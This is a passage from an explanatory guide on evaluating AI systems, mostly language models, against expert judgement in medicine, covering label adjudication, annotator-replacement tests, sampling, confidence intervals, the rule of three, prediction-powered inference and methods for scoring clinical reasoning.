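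The Delphi method is meant to reduce the influence of seniority. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. They repeat this over several rounds until they reach an agreed level of consensus or the rounds run out. The process is slow, and people drop out. Experts may also move towards the middle because they are tired of being outliers rather than because they were persuaded, and the final figures look the same in either case.

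Statistical models can instead give more weight to reliable experts. In the best-known version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, a computer starts with something like the majority vote and estimates how often each expert makes each kind of error. It then uses these estimates to recalculate the most probable label for every case, and repeats both steps until the results settle. This can produce good labels from experts of varying accuracy without anyone knowing the right answers. But the basic model assumes that experts err independently. If four of five trained at the same hospital and share a misconception, the model will overestimate their accuracy and underestimate that of the fifth, who doesn't share it. The model also needs many labels from each expert, which a small medical study seldom has.

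### How wrong labels limit the score

Any label errors that remain after adjudication lower the score of a system that gets those cases right. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system scores 90%, while one that reproduces the panel's mistakes could score 100%. MYCIN's builders ran into a version of this limit with their 90% target.

The effect on sensitivity can be much larger when problem cases are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are true problems, and the panel mislabels 2% of the problem cases and 2% of the rest.

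| | Labelled as a problem | Labelled as fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True problem | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Truly fine | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

A perfect system flags all 50 true problems. But the labels show 68 problems, and the system caught only 49 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 72%. Its measured specificity is 99.9%. Although the labels are 98% accurate, a study that required 90% sensitivity would reject a system that never makes a mistake. For rare conditions, it makes sense to spend most of the adjudication effort on cases that anyone, including the model, has marked as positive. The panel should not know who marked them.

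### Swapping an expert for the model

One common response is to compare the model's score with the agreement between experts. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, which tested models that extract facts from medical reports. On English reports about soft-tissue tumours, the best model scored 0.76 against the final labels, while the two human annotators had scored 0.73 against each other.

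Comparing a model's accuracy with the rate at which experts agree with each other favours the model. Suppose two annotators are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items and make independent errors. They will agree on only 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that is exactly as accurate as they are will score 90% against correct labels, so it will appear to be eight points better than the annotators.

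An interchangeability test avoids the problem by measuring agreement within the group before and after the model replaces an expert. Radiologists already use it to compare types of scan. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, for example, measured how often two readers agreed when both used the standard set of images and when one used a simplified set. The first rate minus the second is the individual equivalence index. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* applies the same idea to AI. It compares the differences between AI and human measurements of heart function with the differences between measurements by different people.

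Suppose pairs of doctors agree on 80% of cases, and a doctor and a model agree on 77%. The index is the difference, three percentage points. If its confidence interval runs from −1 to 7 and the limit is 5, the model has not passed, because a gap of seven points is still plausible. The limit is a matter of judgement, and researchers should choose it before they see the results.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a related procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three people and roughly 50 to 100 cases:

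1. Leave one expert out. For each case, check whether the model or that expert agrees better with the remaining experts. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the expert, and how often the expert does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the expert's after subtracting an allowance from the expert's rate, because human labels cost more.
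4. Repeat this for every expert, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompt, though all six are now old. Within the single task of assessing images of skin lesions, the models passed on features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so a developer should test each part of a decision separately.

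Calderon and colleagues' allowance of 0.2 for expert annotators is generous for high-stakes work, because it lets a model win with a rate almost 20 percentage points below the expert's. Saving money may justify that for labelling research data, but it is a weak argument for letting a model choose someone's treatment.

The original test also requires the same people to label a common set of cases, which busy specialists often cannot do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement across the whole panel falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by no more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed with a standard prompt. With the best prompt for each combination, 95 passed, though selecting prompts this way probably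 overstates the models' performance.

A model that passes any of these tests agrees with the experts about as well as a typical expert does. That is a low standard if the experts are often wrong, and the doctors in the cardiovascular study varied so widely that a typical one made many errors. The tests also cannot detect a mistake that the model shares with the experts. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a system that copies the majority vote gets the highest possible score, even when the majority is wrong.

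### Using outcomes instead

Later outcomes can reveal errors that experts agree on. In the breast screening data, 1,279 women at their first appointment had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screening round. Both readers had independently passed 461 of them. If the readers' agreement is the reference standard, all 461 decisions count as correct, and a model that flagged any of these women would be penalised for a judgement that later diagnosis supports.

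But the standard interval between screens is three years, and only 720 of the 1,279 cancers were found at the first appointment. By the time the others are found, the developer may have replaced the model several times. Some of these later cancers were probably invisible or absent at the first screen, so a reader who passed those women did nothing wrong. As MYCIN's builders recognised, luck also affects whether a good decision leads to a good result. People also move away or stop attending, and Quinn and colleagues had no data from the next screen for 5.4% of women at a first appointment and 10.9% of the rest. Alsherbini and colleagues could not follow up any of their patients, because identifying details had been removed from the recordings.

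A harder problem is that nobody sees what would have happened under a different decision. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, so it cannot directly score a model that would have approved the applicants it refused. In screening, doctors investigate the women they recall, but a slow-growing cancer in a woman they did not recall may stay hidden for years. Acting on a correct warning can also make it look false. If a model predicts a dangerous infection and a doctor prevents it with antibiotics, the record shows a warning with no infection after it.

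Outcomes work best as a standard for judging a model when a later test settles a question of fact, as a biopsy does for cancer, and when everyone gets that test regardless of what the doctor or the model decided. Few treatment or lending decisions meet both conditions. Expert judgement usually has to remain the main standard for the rest, though any available outcomes can help find mistakes that experts share.

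## Which cases should be in the sample, and how many?

Even with a sound reference standard, a validation gives a misleading result if its sample is unrepresentative, however large the sample is. Adding cases improves precision when the sample is representative but small.

### Sampling from ordinary use

The sampling frame is the list of cases that could be sampled. For a system that renews prescriptions, it might be every renewal request that a group of clinics received last year. In a random sample, a computer picks cases from the list so that each has a known chance of selection. In a consecutive sample, researchers take every eligible case that arrives during a set period. Hospitals often find this easier because they have no list of next month's patients. However, a sample from two weeks in July will include very few flu cases.

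Consecutive and random selection both stop researchers from choosing cases because they are interesting, well documented or easy to label. Many studies use neither. *Diagnostic accuracy of OCTA and OCT for myopic choroidal neovascularisation*, a review of eye-scan research, found consecutive recruitment in only two of its five studies. It cites an earlier review in which 8 of 30 glaucoma studies reported consecutive or random selection.

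Exclusions also change the sampling frame. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on dental X-rays from four clinics. They left out cropped and badly exposed films, and patients with conditions that alter bone, such as osteoporosis. Their results apply to clear films from patients without such conditions, but dentists have to read the others too.

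Sets of hard or famous cases have no such frame. Journals publish cases because the diagnosis was surprising, and nobody knows how many ordinary patients a doctor sees for each one. A model that solves 60% of such cases could be right on 70% or 99% of ordinary patients. Textbook examples have the opposite weakness, because textbook writers pick them for clarity. *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis* took its microscope images from two textbooks, partly because the images were high-quality and well annotated, but the slides a pathologist sees every day are less tidy.

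### Choosing cases after seeing the answers

Selecting cases after the models have answered is the most damaging kind of selection. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of GPT-5.0 with that of their own small medical model, which was trained on clinical guidelines. Two physicians read pairs of answers in random order, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the medical model's answer in 93 of 160 judgements and GPT-5.0's in 28, and called the other 39 ties.

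The 30 cases were filtered in several rounds from a public test set of 897. Both models had to have diagnosed the case correctly. MedGuideX's reasoning had to cover at least as much of the reference reasoning as GPT-5.0's did, and be at least 500 characters long. The selection also favoured cases where MedGuideX's reasoning looked better on the four qualities that the physicians later rated. Shen and colleagues disclose all this in an appendix and limit their conclusion to the selected cases.

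Hiding the models' names keeps physicians from favouring a model because of its name, but it cannot correct for how the cases were selected. Across all 897 cases, GPT-5.0 got 55% of the diagnoses right and MedGuideX 41%, so requiring both to be correct also removed the cases on which GPT-5.0 had done better. The physicians' preferences are therefore very weak evidence about how the two models compare in general. MedGuideX's coverage of the reference reasoning steps on the benchmark, 63% compared with 51% for GPT-5.0, is stronger evidence, though an automated grader did that scoring. Drawing 30 cases at random before anyone had compared the answers would have taken the physicians no extra time.

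### Spectrum bias

A subtler form of selection, known in medical research as spectrum bias, arises when the people in a study are easier to classify than the people who will get the test in practice. It typically occurs when researchers recruit patients with confirmed disease and, separately, a group of healthy volunteers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the patients as "the sickest of the sick". Their advanced disease is easy to detect, which raises the measured sensitivity. The volunteers seldom have other conditions that resemble the disease, which raises the measured specificity.

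The same article cites a review of 184 diagnostic studies, in which designs of this type overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold. This ratio combines sensitivity and specificity. If both were really 80%, a threefold overestimate would make them look like about 87%, which could easily carry a system over an accuracy threshold that it should have missed.

AI studies are prone to the same bias. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that developers' own collections may contain more obvious disease, or images taken under better conditions, than routine screening would produce. A test of a language model has this fault if its urgent cases all describe crushing chest pain and its non-urgent cases all describe a pulled muscle. It leaves out the patients in between, who give emergency doctors the most trouble, such as a woman with diabetes who feels vaguely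 unwell and slightly breathless.

It is sometimes hard to avoid recruiting people with and without a condition separately. Researchers who compared two hearing tests for children starting school did this because hearing loss was too rare for any other approach, according to their abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*. With this design, they could estimate sensitivity and specificity but could not directly measure what share of the children who failed a test had hearing loss.

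### Oversampling rare cases

Stratified sampling gets enough rare cases without taking them from a separate source. Researchers divide a single sampling frame into groups, called strata, sample some groups more heavily than others, and then weight the results to match the groups' real frequencies.

Suppose some clinics receive 100,000 requests for repeat prescriptions a year. A computer search finds that 2,000 of them are high-risk because they involve a recent abnormal blood test or a new drug that interacts with the old one. The clinics can afford expert labels for 400 requests. A simple random sample of that size would contain only about eight high-risk requests, so they sample 200 high-risk requests and 200 of the others.

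| | High-risk requests | Other requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per year | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Requests in the sample | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Correct decisions | 140 (70%) | 194 (97%) | 334 (83.5%) |

The unweighted accuracy, 83.5%, applies to a clinic where half of all requests are high-risk. The best estimate for these clinics is the weighted accuracy, (0.02 × 70%) + (0.98 × 97%) = 96.5%. The weighted figure shouldn't appear alone, because at 70% accuracy the system would make about 600 wrong decisions a year on high-risk requests, and these barely affect the average.

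Oversampling widens the margin of error on overall accuracy to about ±2.3 percentage points, compared with ±1.8 for a simple random sample of 400. But it narrows the margin for high-risk requests to about ±6 points, from roughly ±30 with only eight cases. The method works only if the clinics can identify the high-risk group before labelling and know how common it is. OpenAI could in principle weight HealthBench Professional's hardest conversations back to their original share, since it reports how heavily it oversampled them. It could not do the same for the cases that came from doctors looking for weaknesses, because their frequency in ordinary use is unknown.

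The dental study shows how much accuracy can depend on the mix of normal and abnormal cases. Hassanein and colleagues analysed 128 abnormal films and 128 normal ones. ChatGPT-5 had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 12.5%, for an accuracy of 50%. If one film in ten were abnormal, the same rates would give an accuracy of 20%. The model called 87.5% of the films in each group abnormal, so its answers gave no information about which films showed disease.

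### Confidence intervals

A representative sample still differs from the whole by chance. For a proportion p in a random sample of n cases, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This formula works badly for small samples and for proportions near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval corrects for that by pulling the estimate slightly towards 50%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends it for right-or-wrong scores after simulating evaluations with 15 to 100 cases. He advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly redraws cases from the sample, because its intervals were too narrow almost everywhere at those sizes.

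| Cases | Interval if 90% are correct | Interval if 98% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 250 | 85.7% to 93.1% | 95.4% to 99.1% |
| 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% | 96.9% to 98.7% |

The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many. A hundred cases can distinguish a good system from a poor one, but not 90% accuracy from 93%. The interval also accounts only for chance in the choice of cases, so a thousand badly chosen cases would produce a narrow interval around the wrong accuracy.

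### The rule of three

Ideally, the system will make no dangerous mistakes in the sample. But even if it makes none in 100 cases, it may still make dangerous mistakes that are too rare for the sample to have caught.

Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, we ask which p would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

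(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a sample of n cases contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 250 cases, a number that Utah's staged approval of AI prescribing uses, the bound is 1.2%. A system that made 1,200 dangerous mistakes per 100,000 requests would still have a 5% chance of completing 250 cases without a failure, and one that made 300 would do so almost half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need roughly 47,000 cases.

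If an expert needs five minutes per case, 30,000 cases take 2,500 hours. Stratified sampling can reduce the number of hours. If only 1% of requests could lead to a disaster, an overall disaster rate of 1 in 10,000 means a rate of 1 in 100 within that group, and 300 high-risk cases without a disastrous error are enough to support it. The weak point is the assumption that nothing disastrous happens in the other 99%. Lawyers face a similar problem when they sample the documents that review software has set aside as irrelevant.

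### How published studies chose their size

Many researchers choose a number of cases that their experts can manage, then work out how precise the results will be. Zellner, Tuburu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Antibiotic Therapies for Acute Periprosthetic Joint Infections with Implant Retention*, invented 100 patients with infected artificial hips or knees and compared GPT-5's antibiotic choices with those of a team of two surgeons and two microbiologists. They say they based the number on feasibility, and that it gives a margin of about ±10 percentage points when agreement is near 50%. When one oral drug was needed, the model and the team agreed in 57% of cases, with an interval from 47% to 67%.

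Zellner and colleagues also wanted the 100 patients to include uncommon but important situations, such as drug allergies. Only two patients were allergic to fluoroquinolones, a common group of antibiotics. Even if both were prescribed the right treatment, a failure rate as high as 78% would still be plausible for such patients, by the exact version of the rule of three. The team made the invented patients' illnesses and bacteria realistic by matching them to published data. But every patient had an identified organism, whereas laboratories find none in about 5% to 33% of real joint infections.

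In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), six language models wrote 300 exam-style questions, and five physicians answered a random 90 of them, 15 from each model. The team chose 90 to limit the physicians' workload, and states that the comparison was not powered to test superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. The comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 to 15 points. The team took the assumptions for that calculation from Kim and colleagues' comparison of five doctors with DeepSeek-R1.

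The physicians answered 85.6% of the questions correctly and the models 94.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a sample of that size, the result is compatible with no difference and with a large advantage for the models. The 94.4% also overstates the models' accuracy, because Prem and colleagues counted a question as correct if at least three of the six models got it right. A hospital could not use such a system, since it wouldn't know which three were right.

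Other studies calculate their sample size from a target precision or difference. Hassanein and colleagues set margins of ±7 points for sensitivity and specificity separately, and calculated that they needed at least 100 abnormal and 126 normal films. This is better than planning for overall accuracy, which changes with the mix of cases. *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis* had no earlier data, so it assumed an effect that is "medium" by statistical convention, about the gap between 50% and 65%, which required 289 images per group. The arithmetic is correct, but the convention doesn't establish how large a difference would matter to patients. Studies testing whether a system is no worse than experts need a different calculation, based on the non-inferiority margin.

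### Clusters

All these calculations assume independent cases. Cases from the same patient or clinic tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. If every cluster contains m cases, the effective sample size is approximately:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here r is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if cases in the same cluster are no more alike than cases from different clusters, and 1 if they are identical. The dental study used 64 films from each of four clinics. If r were only 0.05, those 256 films would give about as much information as 62 independent ones. Adding more films from the same four clinics would hardly help, but 250 films, ten from each of 25 clinics, would be equivalent to about 170 independent ones.

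Labels are also clustered by expert. If one doctor labels 500 cases, that doctor's habits affect all 500. The interval that Prem and colleagues give for the physicians' accuracy, 79.4% to 91.7%, is calculated for a fixed panel, so it leaves out the variation that would come from recruiting five other doctors. That variation can be large, as in the cardiovascular study, where kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93.

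Repeated readings of the same case are a form of clustering that is easy to overlook. In *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level*, Gillette, Lu and Heston (2025) showed four models 44 chest X-rays of children, twice each, and asked whether the child had bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or neither. Grok 3's accuracy was 23%, with a published interval of 15% to 33%, the width we would expect from 88 independent readings. With 44 independent readings, the interval would be about 13% to 37%. The right width is somewhere in between, because a second reading of the same image adds some information, but less than a new image would.

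### Repeated runs and rewordings

The second readings were informative because, across the four models, they matched the first only 60% of the time. Those models are now old, but newer ones can also give different answers when the same question is repeated or reworded without changing its meaning. A single run therefore samples only one of the answers a model might give.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four, in which the wording, names or picture change but the task stays the same. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The study also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times. The average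 for the same five models was 86%.

Much of that drop comes from small error rates compounding. A model that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time. But some errors were systematic. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused very little trouble. A test that included only one of those three variants would have missed the problem.

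These rates do not carry over to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one screening model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The study is stronger evidence that models with similar scores can differ in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

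Single-try accuracy is still the right estimate of how many mistakes a system will make if it handles each case once. Consistency also matters, because two patients with the same problem should not get different treatment because one of them wrote "BP" and the other "blood pressure". It makes sense to run most cases once or twice, and to run the dangerous ones many times in several realistic wordings. The repeated runs take little work to grade when the right answer is already on file, but far more when an expert has to grade every reply. Extra runs do not replace extra cases. A hundred cases run 300 times each produce 30,000 answers, but they do not satisfy the rule of three for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

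### Sequential testing

Checking results partway through a study can save expert time, because the study can stop once the answer is clear. Gillette and colleagues planned to use 122 X-rays, with one check after about a third of them. They would stop if accuracy was within five points of chance (33%) and was unlikely to exceed 50%. After 44 images, average accuracy was 31%, so they stopped and saved almost two-thirds of the work.

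Developers have to set the stopping rule before they see the first result, and their analysis has to account for every check. A developer who checks the data five times, and stops the first time it passes the usual 5% significance test, has about a 14% chance of declaring success when there is no real effect. Stopping early for failure doesn't carry that risk, but it can reject a system that deserved a longer test. The study may have ended too soon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the four models, because the decision to stop was based on their average. Claude scored 45% on the X-rays, with an interval that reached 55%.

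Sequential testing saves the most time on bad systems. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in 5% of cases, the experts will find the first one after about 20 cases on average and can stop there. If it makes none, they still have to review all 250 or 30,000 cases.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine grades with a small number of expert grades. An automated grader scores every reply, experts grade a random subset, and the difference between their grades on that subset corrects the overall result.

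Suppose an automated grader passes 860 of 1,000 replies, or 86%. Experts grade a random 100 of the same replies.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 78 | 9 | 87 |
| Grader fails | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

On these 100 replies, the grader's pass rate is seven points too high, so the corrected estimate is 86% − 7% = 79%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that a correction of this form is unbiased even if the grader is biased. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about ±6.5 points, compared with ±7.8 for the experts' grades alone.

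That is a modest gain, and Arawjo gives a formula for predicting it. The effective number of expert grades is:

k / (1 − ρ²(1 − k/N))

Here k is the number of expert grades, N is the total number of replies, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts'. In the example, ρ² is 0.39, so 100 expert grades are worth about 154 in a refined version of the method that adjusts how much weight the machine grades get. Improving the grader helps more than adding replies, since even a million machine-graded replies would raise that figure only to about 164. The 100 expert grades still limit how precisely we can estimate the grader's bias.

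The method depends on several conditions:

- Experts must grade a random selection of replies, not the ones that look doubtful.
- Developers must tune the grader on separate data. If they adjust its instructions after seeing the experts' grades, it will look more accurate on those replies than on the rest.
- There should be at least 30 expert grades for each system under test. Arawjo's software refuses to work with fewer than 15.
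- ρ² should be at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, the machine grades add almost nothing.

The correction is needed even when the grader agrees closely with experts. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a biased grader had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, yet tests on its uncorrected scores falsely found a difference between systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. This can happen when a grader gives higher scores for a trait that differs between the systems, such as longer replies.

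Prediction-powered inference is much less useful for rare dangerous mistakes. If one reply in 1,000 contains such a mistake, a random sample of 100 will probably include none, so the correction will provide no information about whether the grader can spot them. Experts then have to grade a separate sample of high-risk cases.

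## How can the reasoning be compared, and not only the answer?

Researchers compare a model's reasoning with experts' in four main ways. They check its steps against an expert's, mark each stage of its work separately, ask it how a new fact should change its view, or alter the case and see whether its conclusion changes. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a short case that shows how these methods differ.

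In one test question, a 62-year-old man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever of 38.4°C and starts coughing up pus. A chest X-ray shows a new area of infection in the right lung, and his white cell count is 8,900 per cubic millimetre. The keyed answer for the most likely bacterial cause is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama 3.3 correctly identified the illness as pneumonia caught in hospital but chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught elsewhere.

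### Checking the steps against an expert's

The experts' explanation of this case has three steps. The fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection. New symptoms and a changed X-ray after a week in hospital suggest hospital-acquired pneumonia. Finally, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause of early hospital-acquired pneumonia in patients who are not on a ventilator. Llama's explanation covered the first two steps, so it scored 2/3.

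Zhou and colleagues built MedThink-Bench from 500 questions of this kind, taken from ten public datasets. Two physicians independently wrote the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled their disagreements. An automated grader is given the question and the model's explanation, and checks whether the explanation supports each expert step, one at a time. The score is the share of expert steps that the grader marks as supported.

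The team compared this method with two cheaper ones, using explanations from twelve models that experts had also scored.

| Scoring method | Correlation with experts' scores |
|---|---|
| Automated grader with the expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Automated grader without them | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Text similarity to the expert explanation | −0.17 to 0.45 |

Text similarity does badly because similar wording can carry different meanings. "The most likely cause is *Staphylococcus aureus*" and "The most likely cause is *Streptococcus pneumoniae*" share most of their words but lead to different treatment. The grader without expert steps scored the models far too high, with averages between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

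Given the list of steps, a grader took about five hours to do what took the experts 62 hours. But the experts were also checking for the steps on the list, so the high correlation mainly shows that people and the grader agree on whether a step is present, not that the list is right. For example, the last step in the pneumonia case refers to early infection, a term doctors usually reserve for about the first four days in hospital, but this patient had been there for a week.

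The score also doesn't drop when a model adds something false. Llama lost no points for calling the white cell count "slightly elevated", although 8,900 is normal. Every step counts equally, even though only the third separates the right bacterium from the wrong one.

These weaknesses may help explain why MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model, had the highest reasoning score but answered only 38% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69%, and a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues point out that mostly sound reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, and flawed reasoning to a correct one. o3 may also have scored lower because it wrote less, since scores of this type tend to favour longer explanations. A hospital that chose a model on its reasoning score alone would have picked one that got most of the answers wrong.

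*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) deals with some of this by marking several qualities separately, each from 1 to 5. Completeness is whether the necessary steps are there, and validity is whether each step follows from the evidence. Factual accuracy has its own mark, which Llama's mistake about the blood count would lower. A model that reaches a sound conclusion by a different route from the expert's still gets credit. Nobody has yet tested whether two clinicians using the rubric would give similar marks.

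### Marking each stage separately

Real cases develop over days, and a doctor who interprets a scan correctly may still choose the wrong drug. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026) divided a kidney specialist's work into nine steps and released the information in three stages.

| Stage | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
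|---|---|---|
| First assessment | Main complaint and early findings | A summary; three possible diagnoses; further questions and examinations; a plan for tests |
| Diagnosis | Test results | An interpretation; an updated diagnosis; a treatment plan |
| Treatment | The treatment given and what happened next | A plan for monitoring; a plan in case the patient gets worse |

In the pneumonia case, Llama would probably score well on the summary and on interpreting the X-ray. It would lose marks for the updated diagnosis, and perhaps for treatment, because some antibiotics that work against *Streptococcus pneumoniae* fail against most strains of *Staphylococcus aureus*. A developer could then see where the reasoning went wrong, which an overall score of 2/3 does not show.

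Yano and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on nine published cases. Four kidney specialists marked every step as incorrect (0), reasonable but not the best (1) or correct (2), without knowing which model had written it. The reported scores appear to be the sum of the four specialists' marks, so the maximum would be 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 7.57 and Llama 4 Maverick 6.23. Across the models, the lowest-scoring steps were listing possible diagnoses (6.56) and planning treatment (6.58), and the highest-scoring were summarising the case and updating the diagnosis (both 7.50). In one case, a patient with kidney disease suddenly developed nocardiosis, a bacterial infection, and the models did not change their treatment plans enough.

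The specialists' marks were not very consistent. The intraclass correlation, which here measures the reliability of the four specialists' average mark, was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect. That implies a reliability of about 0.12 for a single specialist's marks. This may be partly because most marks were high, which leaves few real differences to agree about. With nine cases and such inconsistent marks, the ranking of the steps is tentative.

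A larger comparison of 21 models provides some further evidence that models are weak at listing diagnoses. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that chatbots do increasingly well with comprehensive information about a case, but underperform at listing possible diagnoses when information is missing. Doctors also find it harder to list diagnoses with missing information, so the drop alone does not show that models reason worse than people.

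### The R-IDEA scale

Medical teachers had to assess written reasoning long before language models existed. *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, by Schaye, Miller and colleagues, revised an older scale for marking trainee doctors' admission notes. The new scale, Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA), gives up to ten points. A generous marker could give Llama's explanation of the pneumonia case six.

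| Part of the explanation | Points available | Llama's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A summary with the main risk factors, the complaint, its time course and precise medical terms | 4 | 4 |
| A list of possible diagnoses, with the likeliest identified | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence for the leading diagnosis | 2 | 2 |
| Evidence about the alternatives | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

The cut-off for high-quality reasoning is six, so the explanation passes even though it names the wrong bacterium. Schaye and colleagues did not have the patients' full records, and they marked whether a note showed the reasoning, not whether it was accurate. They expected a supervising doctor to check both. The cut-off also depends partly on how many failing notes the panel's four physicians were willing to accept, and no one has linked it to safe care.

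The scale is much easier to apply consistently than the kidney specialists' marking. When three raters scored the same 50 notes, their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.84, probably because counting stated facts needs less judgement than deciding whether a treatment plan is good. Only 53% of the 252 trainee notes reached six points. The trainees did worst on alternative diagnoses, averaging 0.49 out of 2.

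According to *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, researchers increasingly use R-IDEA to evaluate language models. R-IDEA is probably a weaker test for language models than for trainees, because a model can produce a tidy paragraph on each alternative diagnosis whenever the prompt asks for one, while a tired doctor may leave an alternative out.

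### Asking how a new fact should change belief

The script concordance test measures one part of reasoning, which is judging how far new information should change someone's mind. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain how to write and score one. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new finding. The person rates the effect of the finding on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

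For the stroke patient, a question might be: "If you were thinking of *Staphylococcus aureus*, and a nasal swab then grew that bacterium, how would your view change?" Good doctors could disagree, because roughly a third of healthy people carry the bacterium in their noses. If 15 doctors answered the question, the scoring would therefore give partial credit for the less popular answers.

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
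|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who chose it | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |

The credit for an answer is the number of doctors who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Fournier and colleagues recommend a panel of 10 to 20 doctors, with at least 15 for important examinations. They also recommend including some questions on which the panel disagrees, because these better separate experienced doctors from beginners. Designers of most other tests would discard such questions as faulty.

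In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) gave four models 750 of these questions. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%. The models, which are now long out of date, matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior trainees or fully qualified doctors.

*ER-Reason*, the emergency department test, applies the idea to newer models and real patient records. Mehandru and colleagues wrote 787 questions about 194 cases and collected 2,555 physician annotations, which works out at three for each question plus one for each case's final list of diagnoses. That was too few doctors per question to score answers against a spread of opinion, so they compared the models' answers with a single agreed answer. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which, when the agreed answer is +2, penalises an answer of +1 a quarter as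 much as an answer of −2.

The eight models scored between 0.54 and 0.69. When they also received a physician's explanation of what the new finding meant, their scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.81. The models may therefore have had the relevant medical knowledge but failed to apply it. But some explanations nearly gave the answer away, for example by stating that a finding made one diagnosis the least likely.

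The models' final rankings of the possible diagnoses correlated with the agreed ranking at 0.63 at most, compared with 0.77 between two physicians. Versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned at length before answering did no better at updating than the ordinary versions. One model reached the correct final diagnosis after moving in the wrong direction, an error that scoring only the diagnosis would have missed.

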